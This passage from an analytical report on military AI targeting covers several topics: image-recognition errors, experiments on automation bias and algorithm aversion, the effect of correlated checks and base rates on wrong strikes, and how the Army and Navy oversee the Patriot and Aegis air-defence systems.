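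Matviyuk's figure is for targets the software misses. He and the other makers quoted gave no figure for how often a drone attacks a decoy, a civilian car or a vehicle of its own side. A drone in Ukraine could attack its own side's tanks because both armies use the Soviet-designed T-72, and even perfect recognition of the model would not show which side a tank belongs to. All these mistakes would be hard to count reliably, because a drone that has lost its link sends back no picture of what it hit.

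Lowering the threshold would catch more camouflaged tanks but also more tractors, much the same trade-off that Patriot's designers faced. A low capture rate may therefore be partly the result of a cautious threshold, and a maker who reported a much higher rate would also need to report the false alarms.

### Recognition under changed conditions

Published test results suggest how far performance can fall when conditions change, though the best-known figures are old. According to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, cited by Air Force Times, the Maven system correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The Air Force Times article gives no figure for analysts in the same conditions, so it is unclear how much of their advantage remained.

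In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental targeting program that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. He blamed the training data. For a weapon, this overconfidence matters more than the low accuracy. Designers can guard against low accuracy by making the weapon hold fire when the program's confidence is low. This program reported high confidence even when it was wrong, so a strict confidence threshold would have given little protection.

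Both results come from software that is now at least two years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Newer models may do much better in fog or snow, but a model's score on familiar images does not establish that. Maven's image recognition was first trained on data from American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, when staff tried to use it to track refugees after Russia invaded Ukraine, it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. People had time to notice that problem and collect new images, which they would not have if a drone reached an unfamiliar landscape in the last seconds of its flight.

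Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at a United Nations institute, who expects that battlefields will always vary more than the data used to build and test military AI systems. Enemies add to the variation on purpose. In one experiment, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image recognition system classify it as a speed limit sign. A soldier who discovered a similar trick for tanks could use it to protect his own tanks, or put the pattern on something he wanted the enemy to attack.

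Brookings also reports analyst Larry Lewis's suggestion that uncrewed systems should move closer and look again before firing, since no one dies if the machine is lost. This would help most with objects that are far away or partly hidden. It would help less with a model that has the wrong labels, which could still classify a civil defence vehicle as a target even with a clear view of it.

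## Experiments on automation bias: how often people catch a wrong recommendation

The Israeli military and Ukraine's drone makers both say that a person makes the final decision to strike. How much protection this gives depends on how often that person notices when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have measured this since the 1990s by giving people a task and an automated aid that is usually right, then planting a few errors in its advice.

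Experiments on automation bias count two kinds of error separately. Following a wrong instruction is an error of commission, as when the Patriot crew fired at the Tornado. Missing a problem because the machine did not report it is an error of omission, as may have happened with Maven and the school in Minab.

To measure judgement, an experiment has to record how often people reject right recommendations as well as wrong ones, because anyone can catch every wrong recommendation by rejecting all recommendations. A person who rejects 30 percent of recommendations at random will reject 30 percent of the wrong ones and 30 percent of the right ones. A person with good judgement will reject wrong recommendations at a higher rate than right ones. Some of the largest experiments combine the two rates in their main figure.

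### Missed events and wrong instructions in a simulated cockpit

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes a series of experiments with students. In the first, 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's job on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges that sometimes moved into a red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

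The students faced 100 events in a little over an hour. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told the students that the aid was sometimes wrong but the map and gauges were always right, so a student who checked them every time could have caught all twelve errors.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
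| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for students who had to watch for themselves. They followed about 65 percent of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The comparison with the unaided group matters because it shows that the students were not simply inattentive. They stopped watching because something else was watching for them. (In her discussion Skitka writes that the aided students responded correctly to 65 percent of the unannounced events, but her own averages give 59 percent.)

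Per 100 events, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed, for a net gain of five. The aid was therefore worth having if all mistakes are equally bad, but it did more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. In targeting, the ratio could be much higher, because forces can often attack a missed target the next day but cannot undo a strike on a school.

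The 1.8 is only a rough figure. Unaided students noticed almost all of the six unannounced events but responded correctly to only 82 percent of the ordinary ones. More lenient scoring of the six may explain the difference, since Skitka counted any response to them, even pressing the wrong button, as noticing.

### Whether people ignore the evidence or never look at it

On average, the students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who thought it gave more bad instructions made fewer mistakes, and those who felt it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more. These are correlations among 39 people, so they do not show what caused the mistakes.

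Someone who follows a wrong instruction may have seen the contrary evidence and dismissed it, or may never have looked. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario about an aircraft with an engine on fire. The flight computer indicated that the fire was in engine 1, while the gauges pointed to engine 2. She told the students how reliable each source was, for example 50 percent for the computer and 80 percent for the gauges, and asked which engine they would shut down. Each student answered 18 times, with different reliability figures.

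Most students went with the more reliable source. When the two were equally reliable, their choices divided about evenly overall, though some students consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges. Skitka concluded that people in the simulated cockpit had mostly failed to look at the gauges. This is the more likely explanation, but the written scenario also removed the joystick and the time pressure, so a busy operator might still glance at a gauge, see that it disagrees and dismiss it.

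If Skitka is right, contrary evidence is most useful when it appears next to the recommendation. Operators may miss evidence that is only a glance away, as the Vincennes adviser did when he did not check the altitude on his own display.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. Testimony after real accidents, including that of the Vincennes crew, may therefore include sincere memories of checks that nobody made.

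### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) used a task closer to air defence and a much larger sample, about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided from features such as wing and tail shape whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds.

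After answering in each round, most participants received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied how they described the adviser, saying either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that testing was still under way.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time, but this understates the advice's influence because they had no reason to change an answer that the adviser supported. About half of the advice was wrong, so it contradicted participants about half of the time, regardless of their skill. If they changed their answers only when contradicted, they did so in about 46 percent of those cases.

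Reliance on the algorithm rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this curve, reasoning that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little become overconfident, and those who know a lot understand its limits.

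The curve is fairly shallow, and few people were near the top of it. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. It is also unclear how much of the switching was automation bias, because the main measure counts changes to the right answer and changes to the wrong one equally. In practice, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than guessing, so anyone who knew they were guessing had little to lose by taking advice.

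In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time and the civilians 23 percent. By the same rough calculation, the cadets changed their answers about 28 percent of the time when the advice contradicted them.

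The researchers take this as a sign that cadets trust AI more appropriately, possibly because of their training. The cadets' attitudes fit that reading. They were more likely than the civilians to find AI exciting, but more likely to worry about its dangers and much less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

But the cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, and people who are usually right have good reason to stick with their answers. In the earlier experiment, each extra correct answer in practice lowered switching by only about one percentage point, which suggests that skill explains only a small part of the difference. However, five practice rounds measure skill poorly, which would make the effect of skill look smaller than it is.

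The two groups also took the test three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In between, chatbots made many people familiar with AI and its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that this familiarity matters little for an aircraft identification task, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. The result is encouraging about young officers, but it is weak evidence that any particular course works.

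### Soldiers who distrust the machine

The largest experiments on serving personnel found the opposite of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real system that recommends targets. They tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

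Researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) argues that legal scholars have assumed automation bias in targeting without testing for it. He also warns that this was one study with clear limitations.

The officers who described approving Lavender's targets in seconds also described pressure from their superiors to accept them, which may explain why their accounts seem to contradict this finding. Participants in an experiment have no commander waiting for the next target, and they know researchers are studying their choices. People may distrust a system when asked for their own judgement and still approve its output when their unit expects it.

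The results that Shereshevsky describes compare approval rates by the source of the information, not by whether the recommendation was right, so a lower approval rate does not show that people catch more errors. Soldiers could be approving fewer of a system's correct and incorrect recommendations alike, which would show caution but not an ability to tell the two apart.

The same problem affects the study's most practical finding, that the gap between human and machine disappeared when participants saw more detail about the intelligence. The abstract describes this as encouraging more thoughtful evaluation. Detail should help if it exposes a weak case, such as a target identified only by a phone that has since changed hands, but it will make a wrong target more convincing if it comes from the same faulty record as the recommendation, as it could have at Minab.

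In another experiment, military trainees ignored the labels meant to help them identify what a person was carrying. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian officer cadets to act as gunners protecting a patrol (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached with a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone or camera. The cadets could shoot by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those produced by image recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

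Neither the right labels nor the wrong ones detectably affected the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw for themselves. With 972 decisions, a small effect could have gone undetected, but a bias as strong as the one in Skitka's cockpit experiment would probably have shown up.

The difference between the tasks may explain the results. A gunner can see whether a man is holding a rifle, but a Patriot operator sees only a symbol for an aircraft. People probably rely on a machine most when their own evidence is poor. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people try to tell enemy combatants from civilians using deliberately uncertain evidence. They describe people's trust in a robot's advice as excessive, and found that it made no difference whether the robot was in the room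 or on a screen.

Ignoring a machine's output can be as deadly as following it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the Vincennes, whose crew fired on Flight 655 despite accurate data from the ship's Aegis system. They overstate the case when they write that Aegis correctly identified the flight as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft.

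Ideally, operators distrust only the part that is failing. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which experienced fighter pilots monitored four drones for errors and chose one for a strike. An unreliable drone did not significantly lower their trust in the reliable ones. The pilots had the advantage of watching each drone separately. If all four had carried the same faulty target recognition software, three that flew perfectly would have falsely reassured them.

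### How far the results apply to combat

The use of students as participants is an obvious weakness in this research, but experienced professionals also show automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes from a case study of Airbus and Boeing that cockpit interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Wrong suggestions from software have also made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience.

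A bigger difference is how often the machine is wrong. Skitka's students met a failure every five or six minutes on average, which should have kept them alert. A Patriot operator might go months without seeing one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that also holds in combat, laboratory experiments may underestimate how often crews accept a rare wrong recommendation. Improving the software would then reduce wrong recommendations but make people less likely to notice those that remain.

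The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict. The Israeli personnel were more wary of the machine when more civilians might die, but in Skitka's written scenario the damaged aircraft's distance from an airport made no difference. In combat, danger can also make people more likely to accept a warning. A Patriot crew that doubts a real missile warning risks its own lives, while an officer who trusts the software too much when reviewing a planned strike risks other people's, so results from one job may not apply to the other.

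Skitka's students also had gauges that were always right, and crews seldom have instruments that reliable. A crew whose IFF equipment is broken, like the Gettysburg's, can check carefully and still be wrong, and the experiment did not measure that kind of error.

What the software does by default may also matter. In one simulation of supervising several drones, operators showed signs of automation bias when the software acted unless they vetoed it. Patriot's automatic mode also acts unless its operators veto it.

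The advice in most of these experiments was also very short, often a single label or instruction. Some newer tools use language models to summarise intelligence reports, and Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now often look plausible rather than obviously wrong. Many of Skitka's students did not look at a gauge on the same screen, and finding a mistake in a fluent summary may take more work, because an officer may have to open the original reports.

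For these reasons, the experiments are better evidence that people can make these errors, even when they know the machine is fallible and can check it, than of how often they do. The 65 percent from Skitka's cockpit experiment is not an estimate for any real battery or targeting cell.

### Remedies tested on individual operators

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked at the simulated cockpit either alone or in pairs. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Each crew also received one of three kinds of training.

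| What students learned in training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the map and gauges | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, because people tend to rely too much on such aids and make two typical errors | 2.59 |

Only the last kind of training made a clear difference, reducing the share of wrong instructions that students followed from 64 to 43 percent. It did not reduce errors of omission, perhaps because a missing instruction, unlike a wrong one, gives people nothing to check.

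The word "Verify" had no effect. This is not very surprising, since it accompanied every instruction, right or wrong, so students had no more reason to check one than another.

The more worrying result is that pairs of students did not do significantly better than students working alone. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 percent. If two people missed events independently at that rate, both would miss the same one only about 10 percent of the time. The second crew member had multiplication problems to solve, and each student may have assumed that the other was watching. With only 96 crews spread over 12 combinations of conditions, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest benefit, but it should have detected one as large as independent misses would produce.

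Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, in which case making careless pilots accountable would not make them careful.

Information about accuracy helped when it was specific. In Skitka's written scenario, students who had a figure for each source used the figures sensibly. In the simulated cockpit, students who received only a general warning that the aid could be wrong still followed most of its bad instructions. Horowitz and Kahn's participants followed advice slightly more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, even though that advice was wrong just as often. A specific figure must also be true and current, and Lavender's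 90 percent figure may not have been after commanders lowered the threshold.

Many people recommend that operators form a judgement before they see the machine's advice. The aircraft identification experiments cannot show whether this works, because all of the participants answered first, leaving no comparison group. They do suggest that it is not enough on its own, since members of the public seem to have abandoned nearly half of the answers that the adviser contradicted. Answering first does leave a record of each disagreement, which a supervisor could use to choose cases to review.

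The method also requires giving operators evidence they can judge without the machine's label. On a Patriot screen, the object's height, speed and course would appear before the missile symbol. The Patriot officers who reportedly held their fire on 2 April 2003 relied on the same kind of data.

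## The arithmetic of errors: repeated engagements, shared data and rare enemies

A reviewer who misses some wrong targets can still be useful if other reviewers catch most of them. Several checks work less well together when they tend to miss the same errors, as Skitka's pairs of students apparently did. A few calculations show how much this matters, and why a low error rate can still lead to many wrong attacks. They use illustrative error rates because militaries rarely publish real ones.

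### Three checks that share a source

Suppose a headquarters prepares 1,000 targets and 2 percent of them, or 20, are wrong. Staff put every target through three checks, each of which misses 10 percent of the wrong ones. If the checks are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the chance that all three miss a given wrong target is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. On average, 0.02 wrong targets get through per campaign of this size, or one in every 50 campaigns.

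Now suppose that in 5 percent of cases all three checks rely on the same bad source and miss the error together. In the other 95 percent they are independent, as before. The share of wrong targets that gets through is then

β + (1 − β) × m₁ × m₂ × m₃,

where β is the share of cases with a common cause and each *m* is one check's miss rate in the remaining cases. This comes to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051, so about one of the 20 wrong targets gets through. The common cause affects only one case in 20, but it makes a wrong attack about 50 times as likely.

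The formula also gives the effect of possible improvements.

| Change to the checks | Wrong targets that get through, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 1.02 |
| Each check misses 1 percent instead of 10 | 1.00 |
| Staff add a fourth check that uses the same source | 1.00 |
| Staff add a fourth check that uses a separate source and misses half of all errors | 0.51 |
| The checks share a bad source in 2.5 percent of cases instead of 5 | 0.52 |

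Adding a mediocre check with its own source of information halves the number of wrong attacks, while making the existing checks ten times better barely reduces it.

Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem. An inspector who planted errors would find that each check missed 14.5 percent of them, which is the 5 percent with a common cause plus a tenth of the rest. If the inspector assumed the checks were independent and multiplied their miss rates, the estimate would be 0.06 wrong targets, about 17 times too low. To estimate this correctly, the inspector would have to record how often all three checks missed the same error.

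The value of β also depends on the kind of error. Three people who check a coordinate against the original document probably won't all miss the same typing mistake. But if all 20 errors were outdated labels like the one at Minab, and every check used the database that contained them, β would be 1 and all 20 would get through.

Safety engineers use similar formulas for equipment such as the backup pumps in nuclear power plants. They usually define β as the share of each component's failures that have a common cause, rather than as a share of all cases. Under that definition, with a β of 5 percent and a total miss rate of 10 percent per check, about 0.12 wrong targets would get through instead of one. Anyone who takes a value of β from engineering needs to know which definition it uses.

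### False alarms when enemies are rare

An air-defence crew has a different problem, because most of the objects on its screen are friendly. Suppose the software detects 99 percent of enemy missiles and wrongly labels 0.1 percent of friendly aircraft as missiles. If there are *R* friendly objects for every enemy, the share of alarms that are real is

d ÷ (d + R × f),

where *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The Defense Science Board put the ratio in Iraq in 2003 at about 4,000 to one. With that ratio, each real missile produces 0.99 alarms on average and the friendly aircraft produce four, so only about one alarm in five is real.

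| Friendly objects per enemy | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 20% |

The software is equally accurate in every row. A crew that trained against heavy missile attacks could correctly learn that alarms are almost always real, then go to a war in which most are false. For 90 percent of alarms to be real at a ratio of 4,000 to one, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 36,000.

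The ratio in Iraq was even more extreme for enemy aircraft, since no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British". He concluded that a system unable to tell missiles from aircraft needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

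Patriot's record was far better than the illustration, because nine of its 11 engagements were against real missiles. Two wrong engagements in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, not counting false alarms that did not lead to a launch. But about 60 batteries were operating, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions. If every battery had observed every flight, there would have been almost 2.5 million observations, and an error rate below one in a million per observation would have been enough to produce both shootdowns. The 2.5 million figure is an upper limit, since no radar covered the whole region.

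A second source of evidence can help a great deal, even if it is not very accurate. Suppose the crew also checks a different type of sensor, which confirms 95 percent of real missiles and wrongly confirms 5 percent of friendly aircraft. If its mistakes are independent of the first system's, the share of confirmed alarms that are real rises from 20 to 82 percent, but the crew now recognises 94 percent of real missiles instead of 99. If the confirmation comes instead from other batteries that make the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 20 percent, however many batteries the crew checks.

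The same arithmetic applies to software that scores a whole population. If the Israeli officers' figures for Lavender are right, which the Israeli military disputes, about 3,700 of the people it marked were not militants. That is a false-alarm rate of only about 0.16 percent, because the software scored almost everyone in Gaza.

### How many minutes each target gets

These calculations take the miss rate of each check as fixed, but a reviewer with less time will probably miss more. The average time per target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the working time and divided by the number of targets. For 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one reviewer working without breaks has 1.4 minutes per target, and ten have 14. If the same ten people must do three separate checks on each target, each check gets less than five minutes.

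Recent campaigns, including the first day of the Iran war, have moved at about this pace. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that after three weeks the Iran campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. At that rate, ten reviewers would have 29 to 48 minutes per target. According to Airwars, Israel announced hitting 1,600 Hezbollah targets in 24 hours in September 2024, which would leave ten reviewers nine minutes per target.

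But staff can review fixed targets long before a war. Ten people working eight hours a day for 30 days have almost two and a half hours for each of 1,000 targets. The 14-minute figure applies to targets that staff find and attack on the same day, or to a last check of the whole list just before the war starts.

Software may also make each minute of review more productive. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, as saying that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Taken literally, an eight-hour day of work on one target included 14 minutes of analysis. Ten reviewers could give each of 1,000 targets the same amount over 24 hours if the software did all the collecting. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection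 from someone with reason to be proud of the system, but his point is a good reason not to judge a review only by its length. But an analyst who collects information by hand from several places may notice that two sources disagree, and might miss this if the software shows only a combined result.

CSIS also cites an assessment of Army exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison measures the smaller cell's output, so it does not establish that 20 people would catch as many wrong targets as 2,000, especially if all 20 look at the same screen. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control when AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,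 critics warn*).

Reviewers could spend more time on the targets they doubt most. If they could identify the 50 most doubtful of 1,000 targets, ten people would have almost five hours that day for each of those 50. Like optional vetting, this works only for errors that make a target look doubtful.

### How far a faulty rule spreads

When a weapon chooses its own targets, nobody reviews each one, so the harm from a class error depends on how many matching objects the weapon meets. If each weapon searches its own area and attacks everything that matches, the expected number of wrong engagements is roughly

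D × A × T × W,

where *D* is the number of wrongly matching objects that appear per square kilometre each hour, *A* is the area one weapon searches, *T* is the time it spends searching and *W* is the number of weapons that share the rule. The total cannot exceed the number of shots the weapons carry.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares several weapons that attack radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that someone has chosen. The Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours and can destroy one radar. Scharre also imagines an autonomous drone that could stay airborne for 8 to 24 hours and fire several missiles. Suppose all of them use software that mistakes a certain civilian transmitter for an enemy radar, and that one such transmitter switches on every hour in each 10,000 square kilometres. Like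 this scenario, the search areas and the drone's four missiles are hypothetical.

| Weapon | Area searched | Time | Wrong engagements, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HARM | 10 km² | 4.5 minutes | 0.00008 |
| One Harpy | 500 km² | 2.5 hours | 0.12 |
| One autonomous drone | 5,000 km² | 12 hours | 3.8 |
| Twenty such drones | 5,000 km² each | 12 hours | 75 |

The drone would encounter six transmitters on average, so it would usually run out of missiles while wrong targets remained. The software flaw is the same in every row, but the same drone would do no harm over an empty stretch of sea. The formula overstates the effect of time for objects that never move or switch off, because a weapon that has searched the whole area will not find any new ones.

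Scharre calls the harm a system can do before a person corrects it its damage potential. This depends on how dangerous the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how many shots it has, how far it can travel, and how long people take to notice and stop a failure. He argues that requiring a person to approve each attack lowers the damage potential even if the person does not prevent the first mistake. In the example, an operator who recognised the problem after one wrong strike would save almost three other transmitters per drone. Scharre adds in a footnote that this assumes an operator with enough information to judge, not "merely pro forma approval". An operator who approved everything would leave the total at 3.8.

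The time factor may grow as deployments get longer. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes early autonomous weapons as comparatively simple and constrained, and predicts that AI will make longer and more open-ended deployments possible. A weapon that patrols for a week has 14 times as long to encounter a wrong target as one that patrols for 12 hours, unless someone checks it in between.

### Fewer errors but larger accidents

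Automation can also reduce how often each weapon makes a mistake. Scharre accepts that autonomous systems may well perform better than people under normal conditions. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the many critiques that object to these weapons because they are not human. The mistakes made by the crews of the Vincennes and the gunship over Kunduz show that human judgement can be a low standard.

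Scharre answers that machines of the same type fail together. Suppose 1,000 crews each fire once, with a 1 percent chance of hitting the wrong target. About ten will hit the wrong target, and the total will rarely exceed 20. Then suppose an army replaces the crews with 1,000 identical weapons that work perfectly unless they share a hidden flaw that would make every one attack a wrong target. If the chance of such a flaw is one in 1,000, the average is one wrong attack per campaign, a tenth of the crews' average. But on average, 999 of every 1,000 campaigns would have no wrong attacks and one would have 1,000.

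An army that wants the fewest wrong attacks over many wars should choose the machines, and Scharre's argument doesn't contradict this. His concern matters if 1,000 simultaneous mistakes are much worse than the same number spread over many years. They could be much worse if, for example, the weapons attacked another country's forces during a crisis and started a war.

Scharre probably overstates how independent people are when he argues that thousands of them would be extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. Soldiers also share training, orders and databases. The Army, for example, taught all its Patriot crews to trust the same software. Differences between people protect against shared mistakes mainly when people judge from their own evidence. Identical machines also have an advantage, because once someone has found a flaw, one correction can fix all of them.

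The comparison depends on knowing the chance of a hidden flaw, and the case for machines is weakest on this point. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that even rigorously tested systems may behave unpredictably in real conditions. Scharre relies on normal-accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from cases such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and react too quickly for people to intervene. At Three Mile Island, a leak, a closed valve and another valve stuck open combined within 13 seconds, and the operators took more than two hours to discover the stuck valve.

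The word "eventually" makes the theory hard to disprove, since anything possible will happen if people wait long enough. Its more useful claim is that designers cannot list all the dangerous combinations in advance, so they cannot reliably calculate how often they will occur. If engineers put the chance of the hidden flaw at one in 1,000 and it was really one in 50, the machines would average 20 wrong attacks per campaign, twice as many as the crews.

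A lower error rate per target may also fail to reduce the total number of wrong attacks if forces attack more targets. CSIS describes the first day of the Iran war as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. With ten times as many targets, a 2 percent error rate would have to fall to 0.2 percent to keep the number of wrong attacks per day from rising. A faster campaign might end sooner, so the total over the war need not grow tenfold.

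Little direct evidence exists on whether targeting software has reduced civilian harm so far. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept, examined Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Civilian harm rose afterwards, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This does not show that Maven caused the increase, because more strikes or looser rules could have had the same effect, and the military keeps secret how many strikes the software assisted.

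Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, which the American military rejected. If he was telling the truth, the detection would still have counted as a success in a test of the software, because there was a vehicle there.

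## Oversight designs and the evidence for each

The closest thing to a real-world comparison of oversight designs comes from the US Army and Navy, which have operated similar automated air defences under different rules for decades. Patriot and Aegis can both track an object, assign it an identity and fire at it unless someone intervenes. A November 2024 CSET report compared how the two services ran them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and two soldiers in a van handled each battery's engagements. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each tracked object, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode.

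Aegis crews can also automate one task at a time. For example, the computer can send IFF queries inside a chosen area while the crew assigns identities, or it can pick out threats while a person does the firing. Hawley complained that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing. Some of the difference that CSET attributes to doctrine and training may therefore come from the equipment.

CSET concludes that an organisation's rules and training can instil too much or too little trust in a machine, and that neither the Army's approach to Patriot nor the Navy's approach to Aegis is fail-safe. Its example of a Navy failure is the Vincennes shootdown. A month after the report came out, the Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, shot down a fighter from the carrier it was protecting. Each system now has at least two mistaken shootdowns, which is too few to rank the services. Data on how often crews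 considered firing and decided not to would also help, but nobody has published it.

The accidents differ in where the error entered. Patriot's software supplied the wrong labels in Iraq, while the crews' reasoning played a larger part on the two cruisers. Giving people more of the identification work lets them catch the computer's mistakes, but they can also add their own.

CSET cites a 1991 Navy training manual that warned sailors their ship's IFF set might be faulty, which the Gettysburg's crew needed to know. The manual advised getting as many units as possible to examine the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A hurried crew that followed this advice would treat a fault in its own equipment as evidence that a friendly aircraft was hostile.

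### The Army's reforms after 2003

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Army planned a Fire Coordination Center for each battalion's command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers. The centre would take over engagement decisions from the crews in the vans, provided it could give officers a better picture of the sky within the few seconds available to engage a ballistic missile.

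The Army tried the new centre in a 2006 test, along with software meant to correct the faults behind the shootdowns. Hawley reported that fratricides were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as lost network links and wrongly matched tracks. The crews had completed their scheduled training without reaching the required performance, so these results don't show that the centre was a bad idea. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. The request to release the software to units mostly ignored these problems.

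The Defense Science Board had also recommended exercises with "unbriefed surprises". A useful exercise based on the Tornado case would have a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder descend towards the battery during a drill about something else. By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong.

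But the courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In software tests, crews still made the same kinds of mistake when events departed from the script. This is the most direct evidence on surprise training in real units, and it is discouraging, although the Army never gave crews as much training as Hawley recommended. Trainers can include only the surprises they have thought of, and soldiers who meet the 2003 accidents in every course may come to treat them as one more drill. Surprise training mainly takes instructors' and soldiers' time. A crew trained to expect false alarms may also hesitate over a real missile.

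### Expiry dates for target records

If the target record for the school in Minab had carried an expiry date, the school would probably have had to be reviewed again before the attack. Commanders reportedly received warnings about old intelligence and approved the targets anyway. An expiry date that blocks the target differs from a warning because it prevents an attack unless someone acts to lift the block.

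The evidence that people ignore warnings is stronger than the evidence that blocking works. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, according to CSET. When Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023, it added more alerts and a block that suspends the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. Regulators opened an investigation into the new software a few months later, and CSET considered the software's effect still unclear.

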